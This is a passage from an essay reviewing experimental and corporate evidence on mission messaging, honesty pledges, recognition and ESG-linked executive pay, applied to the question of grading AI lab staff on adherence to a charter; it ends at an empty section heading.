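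For *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2021) hired more than 1,500 workers and told some of them about the firm's good works. The number who cheated the firm by shirking on their main task rose by 24%. According to an account by the business school Chicago Booth, which puts the sample at more than 3,000, the workers transcribed images and got part of their wages in advance. They could cheat by taking the money and doing nothing, or by reporting that a legible image was unreadable.

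List and Momeni explain this by moral licensing, the idea that people who feel they have done something good allow themselves to do something bad. A worker whose job already helps a charity may feel entitled to skip a few images. An engineer at a lab with a noble mission might likewise feel that the mission makes up for a skipped test, although the tasks in this experiment were less serious.

Burbano and Chiles (2022), in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, found that talking about values reduced cheating. They hired online workers to enter information into websites' contact pages, and offered bonuses for phoning the websites' owners to leave a scripted message or do a short survey. Burbano and Chiles secretly owned the websites and phone numbers, so they could see who had skipped the work and who had claimed a bonus for a call they never made.

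One group of workers read a message about the employer's ethics code, another read about its social and environmental commitments, and a third read neither. Half the workers in each group also learned that the employer might monitor their work. Both messages reduced misconduct, and so did the threat of monitoring, but the messages made little further difference to workers who knew they might be monitored. These workers felt that the employer trusted them less. The messages made workers feel they shared the employer's values only when there was no threat of monitoring.

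A graded charter combines a statement of values with monitoring. If the result applied to a lab, it would get roughly the benefit of the monitoring and lose most of the benefit of the charter. Grading still wouldn't be worse than doing nothing, because monitoring worked without the messages. But a firm would have to choose which of the two to rely on. Grading may be the better choice where managers can see most of the conduct that matters, and an ungraded charter may be better where they can't.

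It is unclear why good works increased cheating in one experiment and value messages reduced it in the other. An earlier working paper, *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2018), asked full-time US workers about imagined situations. They said they would be less likely to lie to an employer that did good, because they would feel worse about it. Stated intentions are weak evidence, whereas the later experiment measured what people did. Workers may have taken some credit for good works connected to their own job and so felt entitled to cheat, while an ethics code gave them nothing to take credit for. If so, a lab's charter would be less likely than its philanthropy to increase cheating. None of the experiments described here tested this directly.

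All of this cheating was at the employer's expense. Burbano and Chiles deliberately left out misconduct that benefits the firm. Much of what a lab's charter forbids would benefit the firm, such as releasing a profitable model too early. Loyalty to the firm should discourage employees from stealing from it, but may not discourage them from breaking the charter for its benefit.

### Signatures and reminders

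The cheapest way to make a charter influence people's behavior would be to show it to them at the right moment. Psychologists once seemed to have good evidence that this worked. A 2012 paper in *PNAS* reported that people were more honest when they signed a declaration of truthfulness at the top of a form, before filling it in, than when they signed at the bottom.

The paper had three experiments. In two small ones, with 101 and 60 participants, people reported how many puzzles they had solved and their travel costs, and could claim more money than they were owed. The third involved 13,488 car insurance policies. Customers reported their odometer readings and had a reason to understate how far they had driven. According to Collins in *A default of disbelief*, those who signed first reported driving about 2,428 miles (10.25%) more. Governments spent time and money putting the idea into practice.

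Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, reported six new studies with 5,794 participants. Five of the paper's seven authors had also written the original paper. In the first study, people rolled dice and reported the total. In the next four, they unscrambled words, some of which had no solution, so anyone who reported solving all of them was cheating. The sixth repeated one of the original laboratory experiments with 1,235 people. Signing first made no detectable difference in any of the six. The effect had been more than one standard deviation in the original experiment and was 0.04 standard deviations in the repeat.

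Kristal and colleagues also re-examined the insurance data. Customers who signed at the bottom had started with about 75,000 miles on their odometers, and those who signed at the top with about 60,000. Random assignment of so many customers should have produced nearly equal averages, so something had gone wrong before anyone signed. Outside researchers later published evidence that someone had fabricated the data, and *PNAS* retracted the 2012 paper on 13 September 2021. The retraction date comes from Many Co-Authors' *Living #100* (2023), a page where one of the original authors also lists the failed replications.

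In a well-known experiment on moral reminders, people who tried to recall the Ten Commandments before a task cheated less on it than people who recalled books they had read. In 2018 a group of laboratories repeated the experiment with thousands of participants and found no such effect. Toor notes in a University of Chicago thesis that several other ways of reducing dishonesty have also failed to replicate, and that researchers had not compared them using a standard procedure.

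Pledges may still work despite these failures. Kristal and colleagues tested where on the form people signed, and said they could draw no conclusion about honour codes or oaths in general. Some laboratory studies have found that people who make an honesty pledge before a task cheat less than people who make none. But there is no longer strong evidence that reminders are a cheap and reliable tool. If recalling the Ten Commandments doesn't stop people from cheating on puzzles a few minutes later, having staff recite a charter probably has little effect on their decisions over the following year.

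### From a few dollars to a few million

Carpenter and Gong's students earned $25.74 on average for about an hour. At that rate, they would need about 5,800 hours to earn the $150,000 that the AI lab employee in the earlier example stood to lose from a delayed product. Half of the Southampton students gave up some pence for a charity, and a third of Fehrler and Kosfeld's participants accepted a worse deal for a mission, but it is hard to infer from either result how many people would give up $150,000. The experiments are a better guide to small choices, such as whether to run one more test before going home.

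The experiments also leave out careers, mostly on purpose. Tonin and Vlassopoulos chose a one-off job because employees in a lasting one might work harder for a charity to look good to their boss, which would make it harder to see whether they care about the cause. But grading employees on adherence works through that motive, since a good grade helps only someone who expects to stay and be promoted. The experiments are therefore better evidence about employees' own motives than about whether a charter grade would change their conduct. They also ended while the rewards were still in place, so they can't show whether motivation falls once a firm drops a reward, as Bénabou and Tirole's theory predicts.

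The largest gap in these experiments is that none required a worker to cost the employer money in order to serve the mission, which is the situation a lab's charter exists for. Students who believed in a campaign finished more letters, which helped the campaign. Researchers could test the missing case at low cost by hiring people to check a product and giving them a stake that pays more if the product launches. They could show half of the workers a charter, grade some of that half on following it, and then count how many workers in each group report a flaw that would stop the launch.

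## Trials inside working organisations

In *Mission Motivation and Public Sector Performance*, Khan (2023) tested whether community health workers in Pakistan's Haripur district would do more for the mission or for money. The workers are permanent government employees who visit village households to check on mothers and children, and they had been in the job for 15 years on average. The trial could therefore show how an appeal to the mission affects people who chose their employer long ago, which a one-off online task can't.

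### A video, a bonus or both

Each of the 710 workers has to visit about 156 households every month. Before the trial they were reaching a little over a third of them. They earned a flat salary of about 17,500 rupees a month, roughly the minimum wage, and their managers didn't monitor the visits. According to Khan, nobody quit or was fired.

Khan randomly assigned the workers to groups. One group attended three monthly sessions, where they wrote down what they thought the programme's mission was, watched a video of the district health officer describing it, and discussed with a facilitator whether the officer's description matched their own. The officer said that no mother or child should go without basic health services. Another group could earn 25 rupees for each household they visited beyond their usual number, up to 500 rupees a month, or 2.9% of salary. Some workers got both.

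The sessions included refresher training, so a placebo group got the training without the mission content, and a control group got neither. Every month, surveyors asked ten randomly chosen households per worker whether she had visited and what she had done.

| | Control group | Mission | Bonus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households visited in a month | 35.3% | +5.7 | +9.7 | +7.1 |
| Visits to pregnant women with an antenatal check | 35.9% | +6.0 | +0.7 | +5.6 |
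| Visits to families with young children where she examined them | 45.5% | +3.4 | +2.5 | +3.3 |
| Visits with tuberculosis screening | 36.0% | +5.0 | 0.0 | +4.5 |
| Children with vaccinations on time | 88.8% | +3.8 | +2.2 | +5.6 |

The changes are in percentage points. The bonus increased visits by more than a quarter, and the mission sessions increased them by about a sixth. The placebo training had no clear effect. The bonus group's gains in the rows below the first are small enough to be due to chance. The share of households reporting a child with diarrhoea fell from 29% by 7 to 10 points in all three groups, although Khan calls this result only suggestive.

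The bonus did not make workers neglect their unpaid tasks. They did about as much on each visit as the control group, and more in total because they made more visits. Out of every 100 households, the control group screened about 13 for tuberculosis, the bonus group 16 and the mission group 17. In the online appendix to the version published in 2025, Khan counted the tasks done during visits across all households, visited or not, and found the bonus group 0.19 standard deviations above the control group and the mission group 0.13 above it.

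In the earlier two-task example, an output bonus drew effort away from mission care unless doing one task made the other easier. This was the case in Haripur, where a worker can't examine a child without visiting the family. Senior health officials chose to pay for visits partly for this reason, expecting that workers who visited would also do the rest of their job. Paying engineers for launches probably doesn't lead them to safety work in the same way.

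The mission sessions mainly changed what workers did once they arrived. This may explain why workers with both the sessions and the bonus made fewer visits than workers with the bonus alone. All three groups worked about 15 to 17 minutes longer a day. Those who had attended the sessions seem to have spent the extra time on mothers and children and on more distant homes, so those who were also offered the bonus probably earned less of it. Khan found no crowding out while the bonus lasted, since workers with both made at least as many visits as those with only the sessions.

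In the month after the trial, workers who had only the mission sessions still visited 5.1 points more households than the control group. The bonus group's lead had shrunk to 2.9 points and the lead of the group with both to 2.1, and either could be due to chance. The bonus alone did no visible lasting harm. Visits might have fallen below the control group's level if the payment had weakened workers' own motives, but they did not.

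But by also paying people who had heard the mission message, the health department may have lost much of the message's lasting effect. The gap between the two groups that attended mission sessions is 3 points, or about 6.5 after adjusting for workers' backgrounds, and it comes from a single month of data, so it is weak evidence. This is still the trial's most relevant finding for a graded charter, because grading also attaches money to a mission that managers ask staff to believe in.

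Khan tested other explanations for the sessions' effect. Workers who met a facilitator alone improved as much as those who met in groups of 20 to 30, which is evidence against peer pressure as the cause. Workers who attended felt no more monitored than other workers. A year later, Khan's team asked the workers whether they would do unpaid work listing households with pregnant women and young children. Workers from the mission sessions were 16 percentage points more likely to agree than those from the bonus group.

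The sessions were also cheaper, at about 39 rupees for each additional visit compared with 74 for the bonus. Independent checks on the visits would have cost the department 676 rupees per worker, more than the 500 it set aside for the bonus itself. A lab that graded adherence to its charter would also need an independent check, which would be far harder than asking a family whether a worker had visited.

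The sessions may have worked well because there was a lot of room for improvement. The department seldom mentioned its mission in routine work, and workers were skipping nearly two-thirds of their visits. Staff at an AI lab hear about the mission often, and many already work long hours. Serving the mission also took only the health workers' time, and none of them would lose savings by doing it. Workers who received both treatments came closest to having mission-linked pay, but their bonus depended on the number of visits, not on anyone's opinion of how well they served the mission.

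### Stars instead of money

An organisation can also use recognition to reward work for its mission. For *No margin, no mission?* (2014), Ashraf, Bandiera and Jack worked with a public health organisation in Lusaka, Zambia, that trained hairdressers and barbers to sell female condoms and talk to customers about HIV. They randomly assigned 205 areas of the city, with 1,222 stylists, to four schemes. Depending on the scheme, stylists got no reward, 10% of the price of each pack, 90% of the price, or a star for each sale, stamped on a thermometer-shaped display in the salon.

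Stylists rewarded with stars sold about twice as many condoms as the others, and the effect lasted all year. Ashraf and colleagues estimate that the stylists would have sold 23,102 condoms if all of them had received stars, 12,562 with the 90% margin, 12,006 with the 10% margin and 10,732 with no reward.

The money probably had little effect because the amounts were so small. A pack sold for about 10 cents, and the average stylist restocked nine packs in the year, so the 90% margin came to roughly 80 cents. The poorest stylists did seem to respond to it. The trial therefore shows that recognition can motivate people more than trivial sums do, but it provides little evidence that recognition would motivate them more than a stock grant.

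At the training day, Ashraf and colleagues measured stylists' motivation by giving each of them 12,500 kwacha, about $2.50, and inviting them to donate some of it to a charity caring for HIV patients. Stylists who gave more than the median sold 51% more condoms than the average stylist without rewards. They also responded more strongly to both money and stars. J-PAL's *The Role of Incentives in the Distribution of Public Goods in Zambia* reports that stars had more than twice the effect on stylists who cared about the cause.

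In Bénabou and Tirole's theory, visible rewards can make good conduct look mercenary. The stars may have avoided this because they can't be spent, so a stylist with a thermometer full of stars still looked committed to the cause. The stars also seemed to work better where more neighbouring salons had them, which suggests stylists cared about their standing with peers.

A lab could similarly give public credit to an engineer who finds a dangerous flaw. But unlike the Zambian stars, which were based on a count of sales, an award for living up to a charter would depend on a manager's judgement and so be open to favouritism.

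### Better work or different workers

Haripur's health workers almost never leave, so the sessions there could only change people already in the job. In a private firm, an appeal to purpose can also change who stays. *Meaning at Work* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects at a consumer-goods multinational with about 124,000 employees.

The firm runs a workshop called Discover Your Purpose. Employees prepare with readings and written exercises, then spend a day telling stories from their lives to a small group and drafting a one-sentence statement of their purpose. The head of human resources, for example, settled on being "a firework artist". Employees then consider whether they can pursue that purpose in their job.

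The trial covered 2,976 entry-level office staff in 14 countries. Ashraf and colleagues invited a randomly chosen half, and 65% of those invited accepted. Over the next two years, the invitation raised the yearly rate of departures by 2.8 percentage points, from 13.2%, and cut the proportion of staff performing below the expected standard by 2.6 points, from 10.4%.

To separate the effect of better work from that of departures, Ashraf and colleagues repeated the calculation with each employee's score from before the trial. Those scores are fixed, so their average among the remaining staff can improve only if weaker performers leave. Departures explained half of the fall in poor performance, and improvement among the people who stayed explained the other half. Departures also explained two-thirds of the increase in bonuses.

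The people who left tended to be well paid but find little meaning in the job, and those who stayed reported feeling closer to the company. Mission-driven firms hope for this selection effect, but here each person judged the job against their own purpose, not the firm's. At an AI lab, unvested shares would probably lead more well-paid people who find little meaning in the job to stay.

The workshop is in some ways the opposite of grading employees on adherence. Employees chose whether to attend, and neither managers nor the personnel department could count attendance towards ratings or promotion. An employee who decided the job had no meaning could say so without penalty. Ashraf and colleagues argue that staff will take part only if they trust the firm not to worsen their terms afterwards to keep the gains for itself. If a lab graded employees on how well their purpose matched its charter,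 many would presumably write one that matched.

The firm could not have learned any of this from its own records. Top performers were more likely to sign up when left to themselves, so in the records attendees were more likely to stay than non-attendees, even though the invitation actually made people less likely to stay. Ashraf and colleagues estimate that the workshop returns 3.8% on its cost if the gains last one year and 72% if they last two.

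### What pay tells applicants

Pay can also affect selection before anyone starts work. In *Financial Incentives as Signals*, Deserranno (2019) varied the earnings that applicants could expect when the development organisation BRAC recruited village women in Uganda for a new job as health promoters. The experiment covered 4,863 women. Higher expected earnings attracted 36% more applicants and made BRAC more likely to fill each post.

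But the women took higher earnings as a sign that the job did less good for the community, and the most socially motivated became less likely to apply. A summary of *Financial Incentives as Signals* puts the loss of such candidates at 13 percentage points. The most socially motivated recruits also stayed longest and performed best.

A trial in Zambia seems to contradict this. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, 2020) took part in the government's national recruitment drive for a new health care post. The recruitment materials emphasised career prospects in some districts and, according to the paper's earlier version, *Do-Gooders and Go-Getters*, benefits to the community in others. Everyone hired had the same career incentives (IGC, *Recruiting and motivating community health workers*), so any difference in performance had to come from who applied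 and who got the job.

The career message attracted applicants who cared less about others on average, much as higher pay did in Uganda. But there was no such difference among the most talented applicants, who were the ones the government hired. Recruits drawn by the career message provided more services than those from the other districts, more people used the local clinics, and child malnutrition fell by 25%.

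The two trials largely agree about applicants but differ about recruits, probably partly because one employer had more choice than the other. In Uganda, higher earnings made posts more likely to be filled, which suggests that BRAC often had few candidates, so a less caring pool meant less caring staff. An employer that can pick the best two of twenty applicants can still hire caring staff when most of the pool cares less.

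Another reason the Ugandan and Zambian results differ is that the Ugandan job was entirely new to the women, so they used the pay to guess what sort of work it was. Applicants in Zambia may have inferred less about how much good the job does from the career prospects of a government health post. The two jobs may also have required different qualities. In Uganda, social motivation predicted who would do well, while in Zambia the additional recruits were more talented and equally motivated.

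AI labs are probably closer to the Zambian government, because they can choose from many talented people and applicants can read a great deal about them before applying. But equity in a lab is much more tempting than a career in public health, so a lab's most talented applicants may be less committed than Zambia's were.

A trial with agricultural extension workers in Sierra Leone had results closer to those in Pakistan. Voors, Humphreys and colleagues found that financial incentives and community monitoring both mattered, with limited crowding out, but reported "no good news" about recruitment (*Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*).

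### An oath for bankers

The Dutch government requires every employee in the financial sector, including receptionists, to take an oath of good conduct. The oath came out of politicians' efforts, begun during the 2008 crisis, to restore confidence in the banks. Bank employees who break the attached rules of conduct can be brought before a disciplinary body outside the firm, which makes the oath the closest thing to an externally enforceable charter that individuals swear to.

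In *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice* (Weitzel and Kirchler, 2022), professional auditors asked 201 Dutch financial advisers a question that set the bank's interests against the client's. The trial's registration, *Moral nudges and financial advice* (Kirchler and Weitzel, 2020), describes one version in which the auditor mentioned the banker's oath before asking for advice. Advisers who heard a direct reference to the oath were less likely to put the bank first. The effect was smaller than Dutch regulators had predicted.

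The trial randomised the reminder, not the oath, because every adviser was already legally required to swear it. It therefore can't show how advisers would behave without the oath. But the reminder had an effect, so at least some advisers had not been acting on what they had sworn.

Moral reminders failed when researchers repeated the well-known laboratory experiments on cheating, but this one worked. Advisers may have assumed that a client who mentioned the oath knew how to complain. If so, the reminder worked through fear of discipline as well as conscience, and it would do less where a breach has no consequences. The client was also the person whom bad advice would hurt. In a meeting about releasing an AI model, a colleague can quote the charter, but the people whom a dangerous model might harm are not present.

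The oath carries penalties for breaches but no reward for exemplary conduct, unlike a system that promotes people for upholding a charter. None of these trials graded staff on adherence to a charter and paid them accordingly. Khan combined a mission with pay for something a surveyor could count, and the multinational left purpose out of its ratings.

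## What company data and surveys show

The largest body of data on mission-linked pay comes from executives at big listed companies. Many boards tie part of executives' pay to environmental, social and governance (ESG) targets, such as carbon emissions, workplace injuries or the proportion of women in management. American companies have to describe their executives' pay each year in a proxy statement, a document for shareholders to read before the annual meeting, so researchers can follow hundreds of companies over many years. Executives have millions of dollars at stake, much of it in shares, which makes their position closer to that of AI lab staff than the position of the health workers and hairdressers in the trials, who earned modest sums.

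### How much pay depends on the targets

*Corporate governance and the rise of integrating corporate social responsibility criteria* (Flammer, Hong and Minor, 2019) uses proxy statements from 2004 to 2013 to study executive pay in the S&P 500, an index of large US listed companies. Over that period, the share of companies with social or environmental criteria in executive pay rose from 12% to 37%. The criteria were most common in polluting industries, with 57% of mining companies using them compared with 9% of retailers. *ESG Overperformance?* (Badawi and Bartlett, 2024) reports that the share across the index had reached 63% by 2023, and that every energy company in it had at least one such target.

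The sums tied to ESG targets are small. On the averages in Badawi and Bartlett's data, a chief executive whose pay would be $10 million if every target were met would get about $1 million in salary, $1.8 million as an annual bonus and $7.2 million as a long-term award, mostly in shares. The ESG targets are nearly always in the annual bonus, where they determine about $250,000. The executive would lose the same amount if the long-term award fell 3.5% in value.

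About 50 of the 500 companies also put ESG targets in the long-term plan. Even among companies that put them in both plans and disclosed the details, the targets determined only about a tenth of the chief executive's pay.

*The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2023) examines the 2020 pay of chief executives at 97 of the largest US companies. Just over half of the companies used ESG targets. Only about a quarter of those disclosed how much the targets counted toward pay, and most of the disclosed weights were between 1.5% and 3% of total pay.

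### What happened after companies adopted them

Small rewards might still change what executives pay attention to. To look for this effect, Flammer and colleagues compared each company with itself before and after it adopted the criteria, and controlled for trends that affected all companies. Cohen, Kadach and colleagues did much the same in *Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance* (2023), with a larger, more recent international sample.

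| | Flammer and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | S&P 500 companies, 2004–2013 | 4,395 companies in 21 countries, 2011–2020 |
| Emissions | Toxic emissions 8.7% lower | Carbon emissions lower only where the target was for carbon |
| Social and environmental ratings | 5.2% higher | Higher from two of three rating agencies |
| Financial results | Company value 3.1% higher | No improvement, and slightly lower share returns |

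Both studies found that specific targets did better than general ones. In Flammer and colleagues' data, toxic emissions fell by about 13% after a company adopted criteria aimed at the environment or local communities, while criteria about employees, customers or general good conduct had no clear effect on emissions. Cohen and colleagues found no detectable change in carbon emissions among companies with ESG targets as a whole, but a fall among those with a carbon target, which only 172 of the companies had ever used. A score for adherence to a charter is more like the general criteria than like a carbon target.

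The two disagree about the financial effects. Flammer and colleagues think the criteria direct managers towards neglected groups, such as local communities, that matter to profit in the long run. In their data, a company's market value rose soon after it adopted the criteria, but its profits took about three years to rise much. If they are right, the criteria mainly correct managers' impatience, and the company gives up no profit in the long run. That would benefit both shareholders and the public, but a charter is needed most when the mission loses money.

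The carbon targets that Cohen and colleagues studied look a little more like a financial sacrifice. Companies that used them had lower emissions, but also annual share returns about 8 percentage points lower. A bad year could explain both, because a company with falling sales produces less and so emits less. Cohen and colleagues describe their results on outcomes as "not statistically strong" and point out that any financial benefit might appear later.

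They also found that at companies with ESG targets, a 1% cut in emissions went with a rise of about 0.05% in executives' salary and cash bonus. An executive who earned $3 million in cash and cut emissions by 10%, a major undertaking for most companies, would have received about $15,000 more. They found no link at companies without the targets.

### Companies that adopt a target already differ

Suppose an electricity company plans to close its oldest coal plant in two years. The board knows that emissions will fall, so it adds a carbon target to the chief executive's bonus. Emissions fall and the executive collects the bonus. A before-and-after comparison would show that emissions dropped once the target was in place, although the plant would have closed anyway.

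Companies that adopt ESG targets are unusual to begin with. In Cohen and colleagues' sample, they typically emitted about seven times as much carbon as the others and were about twice as large, with more women on their boards and better ESG ratings. A company that had publicly pledged to cut emissions was about 12 percentage points more likely to have an ESG target the following year, after allowing for its size, industry and other characteristics. The board may well have already decided to act on emissions before it made the pledge or set the target.

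Comparing each company with itself over time controls for fixed differences between companies, such as industry. It doesn't control for a new decision to pollute less, which could lead a company both to adopt a target and to clean up its factories. Ideally, some companies would adopt a target for reasons unrelated to their plans, as if assigned at random in an experiment.

Flammer and colleagues came closest to this by using changes in state law. Many US states have passed statutes that let directors consider the interests of employees, communities and the environment as well as shareholders. After Texas passed one in 2006 and Nebraska in 2007, companies incorporated there became about 14 percentage points more likely to put social criteria in executives' pay. Companies didn't choose when these laws passed, so Flammer and colleagues could estimate the effect of the criteria from the companies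 the laws had prompted to adopt them. The estimates were almost identical to their earlier ones.

I wouldn't put much weight on this test. It depends on two states, as Flammer and colleagues acknowledge, and such a close match is a little surprising when so few companies contribute to it. The law may also have changed companies' behaviour directly. Flammer and colleagues concede this for the social responsibility ratings, but it seems just as possible for emissions, because a director who may lawfully consider the neighbours' health can approve a cleaner factory without any change to the bonus plan.

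### Targets that executives nearly always meet

A target can't motivate an executive much if they expect to meet it without trying. Badawi and Bartlett used the 2023 proxy statements to measure how often executives met the goals in their annual bonus plans.

| | ESG targets | Financial targets |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that disclosed enough to classify | 247 | 479 |
| Met or beat every target | 76% | 44% |
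| Missed some targets | 21% | 33% |
| Missed every target | 2% | 22% |

Only 6 of the 247 companies missed all their ESG targets, while 107 of 479 missed all their financial targets. The strength of a bonus as an incentive depends on how much effort raises the executive's chance of receiving it. Suppose the $250,000 bonus in the earlier example pays out 95% of the time if the chief executive makes a real effort and 85% of the time if they ignore the target. The effort is then worth $25,000 to them on average, or a quarter of one per cent of their pay.

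High success rates could also mean that these companies were good at what they set out to do. Badawi and Bartlett tested this with ratings from three agencies and found that companies that met all their ESG targets had no better ratings than the rest, before or afterwards. The agencies often disagree, so this is only moderate evidence. Of the 59 companies that missed at least one target, more than a third missed one for worker safety, usually an injury rate that companies report to the US safety regulator. When someone outside the company collects the number, it is harder for the board to set an easy target or be generous about the result.

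Badawi and Bartlett conclude that weak oversight is the more likely explanation. Companies that met all their ESG targets received more votes against their executives' pay, while meeting financial targets had no such link. But the usual measures of a powerful chief executive or an entrenched board didn't predict success with ESG targets. Some of the votes could also have come from shareholders who disliked ESG targets on principle. The evidence that the targets are easy seems strong to me, but the evidence that bad governance is the cause is weaker.

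Outsiders usually can't tell whether a target was difficult. Bebchuk and Tallarita checked whether each company disclosed a clear goal, the result, and enough context to judge how ambitious the goal was. Nine companies disclosed both a clear goal and the result for at least some of their targets. Only one, the energy company Exelon, met all three requirements, and its targets were for the length and frequency of power cuts, which are ordinary measures of an electricity company's performance. Another energy company, Duke, reported 0.33 injuries per 100 employees against a target of 0.37 but didn't give the previous year's rate, so its shareholders couldn't tell whether safety had improved.

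Of the 31 companies that mentioned diversity as a criterion, only five named a specific goal. The others used vague language or left the matter entirely to the board.

Executives can also manipulate clear targets. Bebchuk and Tallarita point out that an executive can meet a carbon target without helping the climate by selling the dirtiest plants to a private buyer who keeps supplying the company, and can raise average pay without helping workers by outsourcing the worst-paid jobs. An AI lab that paid bonuses for a low number of safety incidents would have a similar problem, since the people receiving the bonuses would have some say over what counted as an incident.

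### The case for the targets

Bebchuk and Tallarita think ESG targets are of questionable benefit to the public at best, and a convenient way for executives to be paid more. Chief executives have a lot of influence over their boards, and vague targets give a friendly board an excuse to pay them more. Critics dispute this view on several grounds.

Cohen and colleagues found no signs of overpayment at companies with ESG targets. These companies did not pay their chief executives unusually well after accounting for other differences, and they had slightly more independent directors. Earlier US research also found that better-governed companies were more likely to adopt such targets. Bebchuk and Tallarita reply that leaders who worry about how shareholders see their pay may be the most inclined to disguise it. This is possible, but it makes their claim hard to test, because either good or bad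 governance could then count as evidence for it.

Ira Kay, who founded the pay consultancy Pay Governance, argues that the targets reflect sincere business strategy. According to the Center On Executive Compensation's *In Defense of ESG Metrics in Incentive Plans*, Kay thinks that boards consider the interests of employees and communities partly because investors press them to, and partly because this is "essential to [company] survival and success". Consultants earn fees for designing these plans, so Kay isn't neutral. Kay's argument also implies that the targets reward conduct that is good for the company anyway. That may be a good reason for a board to adopt them, but it is little help to a lab whose charter could require it to give up a profitable product.

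A report by Kay's firm found that executives were somewhat less successful at meeting ESG targets than financial ones, the opposite of Badawi and Bartlett's result. The difference might come from the years each study covered, since profit targets are easier to meet when business is booming. Bebchuk and Tallarita accept that adding a harder target to a bonus of fixed size would reduce executives' pay, but they suspect that ESG targets help boards justify a larger bonus.

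There is some evidence that vague goals, Bebchuk and Tallarita's main complaint, can be useful. Michaely (2024), in *Implicit versus explicit contracting in executive compensation for environmental and social performance*, compared companies that wrote explicit environmental and social targets into pay with companies that linked pay to this performance implicitly, which leaves more to the board's judgement. Explicit schemes were associated with better results on goals that a company can measure precisely, such as emissions, while implicit schemes did not improve these results. For goals that are harder to measure, such as community engagement, implicit schemes worked and could do better than explicit ones.

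This is probably the most encouraging result in the company data for a lab that wants to grade its staff on a charter, because adherence to a charter is much more like community engagement than like tonnes of carbon. But a board judging a few executives is in a different position from several hundred managers judging their own teams. Community engagement also usually costs little and may improve a company's reputation, so a board has more reason to reward it honestly than to reward an executive who stopped a profitable launch.

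Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a board uses its judgement seriously. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are ESG Metrics in Executive Compensation All Hat and No Cattle?* (2024) summarises research which found that large companies, especially in finance, often list many discretionary ESG criteria without giving them meaningful weight, which for many of them may be a form of greenwashing. Energy, utility and manufacturing companies tended to use binding criteria with more weight. In those industries, using less energy also cuts costs, and lower emissions can avoid penalties. Companies therefore seem to tie meaningful pay to social goals mostly where those goals also serve profit.

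### Does the rest of the pay change?

In the two-task example, the mission bonus had to grow with the output bonus, so a firm could protect the mission more cheaply by paying less for output. Researchers who answered the critics in ProMarket make a similar argument about executives. They found that pay became less sensitive to financial performance, with no matching short-term change in profits or share returns. They argue that how companies redesign their other incentives matters as much as whether they adopt ESG targets. A weaker reward for profit could leave executives freer to work on social goals, even when those goals are poorly measured.

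Cohen and colleagues found some evidence of the opposite. When companies in their sample added ESG targets, the weight on financial measures tended to rise, and the weight on other non-financial measures fell. A company might, for example, replace a customer satisfaction target with a carbon target and leave the reward for profit unchanged. The two results may be compatible, since a measure's stated weight isn't the same as how much pay actually changes with it. Few companies disclose their weights in full, so it's hard to know which pattern is more common.

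Investors also seem to draw conclusions from these arrangements. *Feet to the Fire*, a Stanford review of the research, describes a 2023 study by Desai, Lam, Li and Rajgopal of oil and gas companies that announced targets for cutting carbon. Shareholders reacted badly to the announcements, but less badly when the company had put the targets in its executives' pay contracts. Perhaps they took the contracts as a sign that the board expected the cuts to pay for themselves. If they had thought the contracts would force executives to cut carbon at the company's expense, they should have reacted worse.

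### From climate and diversity to AI

Boards set executives' bonus plans every year, so they can remove a target as easily as they added it. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that companies were dropping diversity targets from bonus plans under pressure from conservatives. Badawi and Bartlett cite this as a sign that investors' enthusiasm was past its peak. A year later, in conference slides for *ESG Overperformance?*, Badawi and Bartlett (2025) wrote that tying bonuses to such targets "is (was?) pervasive" among large US firms.

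It isn't clear how far the retreat has gone, but investors' influence on the targets helps explain it. In Cohen and colleagues' data, companies were more likely to have an ESG target after meetings or calls with at least one of the three largest asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. A company that adopts a target to please its investors has little reason to keep it when investors or politicians start to object. OpenAI similarly dropped its profit caps once they became an obstacle to raising money. A target can protect a mission from outside pressure only if the board can't remove it quickly, and annual bonus plans don't prevent the board from doing so.

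*AI in Incentive Plans*, Haggerty's review for the pay consultancy Pearl Meyer, covered about 2,500 proxy statements that US companies filed in 2026. Only 58 companies, or 2%, included AI in their executives' incentives in any form.

| How the 58 companies included AI | Share |
|---|---|
| As part of a broader goal, such as modernising technology | 60% |
| In a judgement of the executive's own performance | 28% |
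| As a separate AI measure | 12% |

Most of these companies reward the adoption of AI. One industrial company replaced the ESG part of its annual bonus with a measure of AI adoption and use, worth roughly 5% of the bonus. Another company included AI governance in an executive's personal goals, which covered setting guidelines for AI use and managing the risks. A life sciences company and a financial services company set goals for both AI governance and adoption. Haggerty's remaining examples concern efficiency, productivity and new digital tools. These companies use AI, and incentives at the labs that build it could be quite different.

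Haggerty is cautious about such measures because a company can meet a deployment target by rolling out a tool that nobody uses. The same could happen with a safety target, such as a number of completed evaluations.

### What companies say they value

Most large companies publish a list of values, which costs them almost nothing, whereas a bonus tied to an ESG target costs at least some money when it pays out. In *The Value of Corporate Culture*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2015) collected the values that S&P 500 companies advertised on their websites and found no link between those values and company performance.

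They got a different result when they looked at what employees thought. Using employee surveys by the Great Place to Work Institute, they measured integrity by whether employees agreed that managers' actions matched their words and that managers were honest and ethical in business. Companies that scored higher on this measure tended to perform better.

This doesn't establish that integrity causes success, because employees of a successful company may get raises and keep their jobs, and so think better of their managers. But it suggests that asking the staff would reveal more about whether a company follows its charter than reading the charter would. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales also found that listed companies were less able to sustain integrity than private ones.

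*When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?* (Sull, Turconi and Sull, 2020) compared the official values of several hundred large companies with employees' reviews on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers anonymously. It found no correlation between the values a company emphasised officially and how well its employees thought it lived up to them. A company that advertised respect, for instance, was no more likely than others to get good reviews for it.

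Published values predict so little because companies tend to choose the same ones. Most list integrity, for example, so the word doesn't help an applicant decide which of them to trust. People who write Glassdoor reviews may also be unusually happy or unhappy with their employer. OpenAI's promise to assist a rival is more specific than a value like integrity, but much of the rest of its charter is closer to the statements that Sull and colleagues studied.

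### What investors, directors and executives believe

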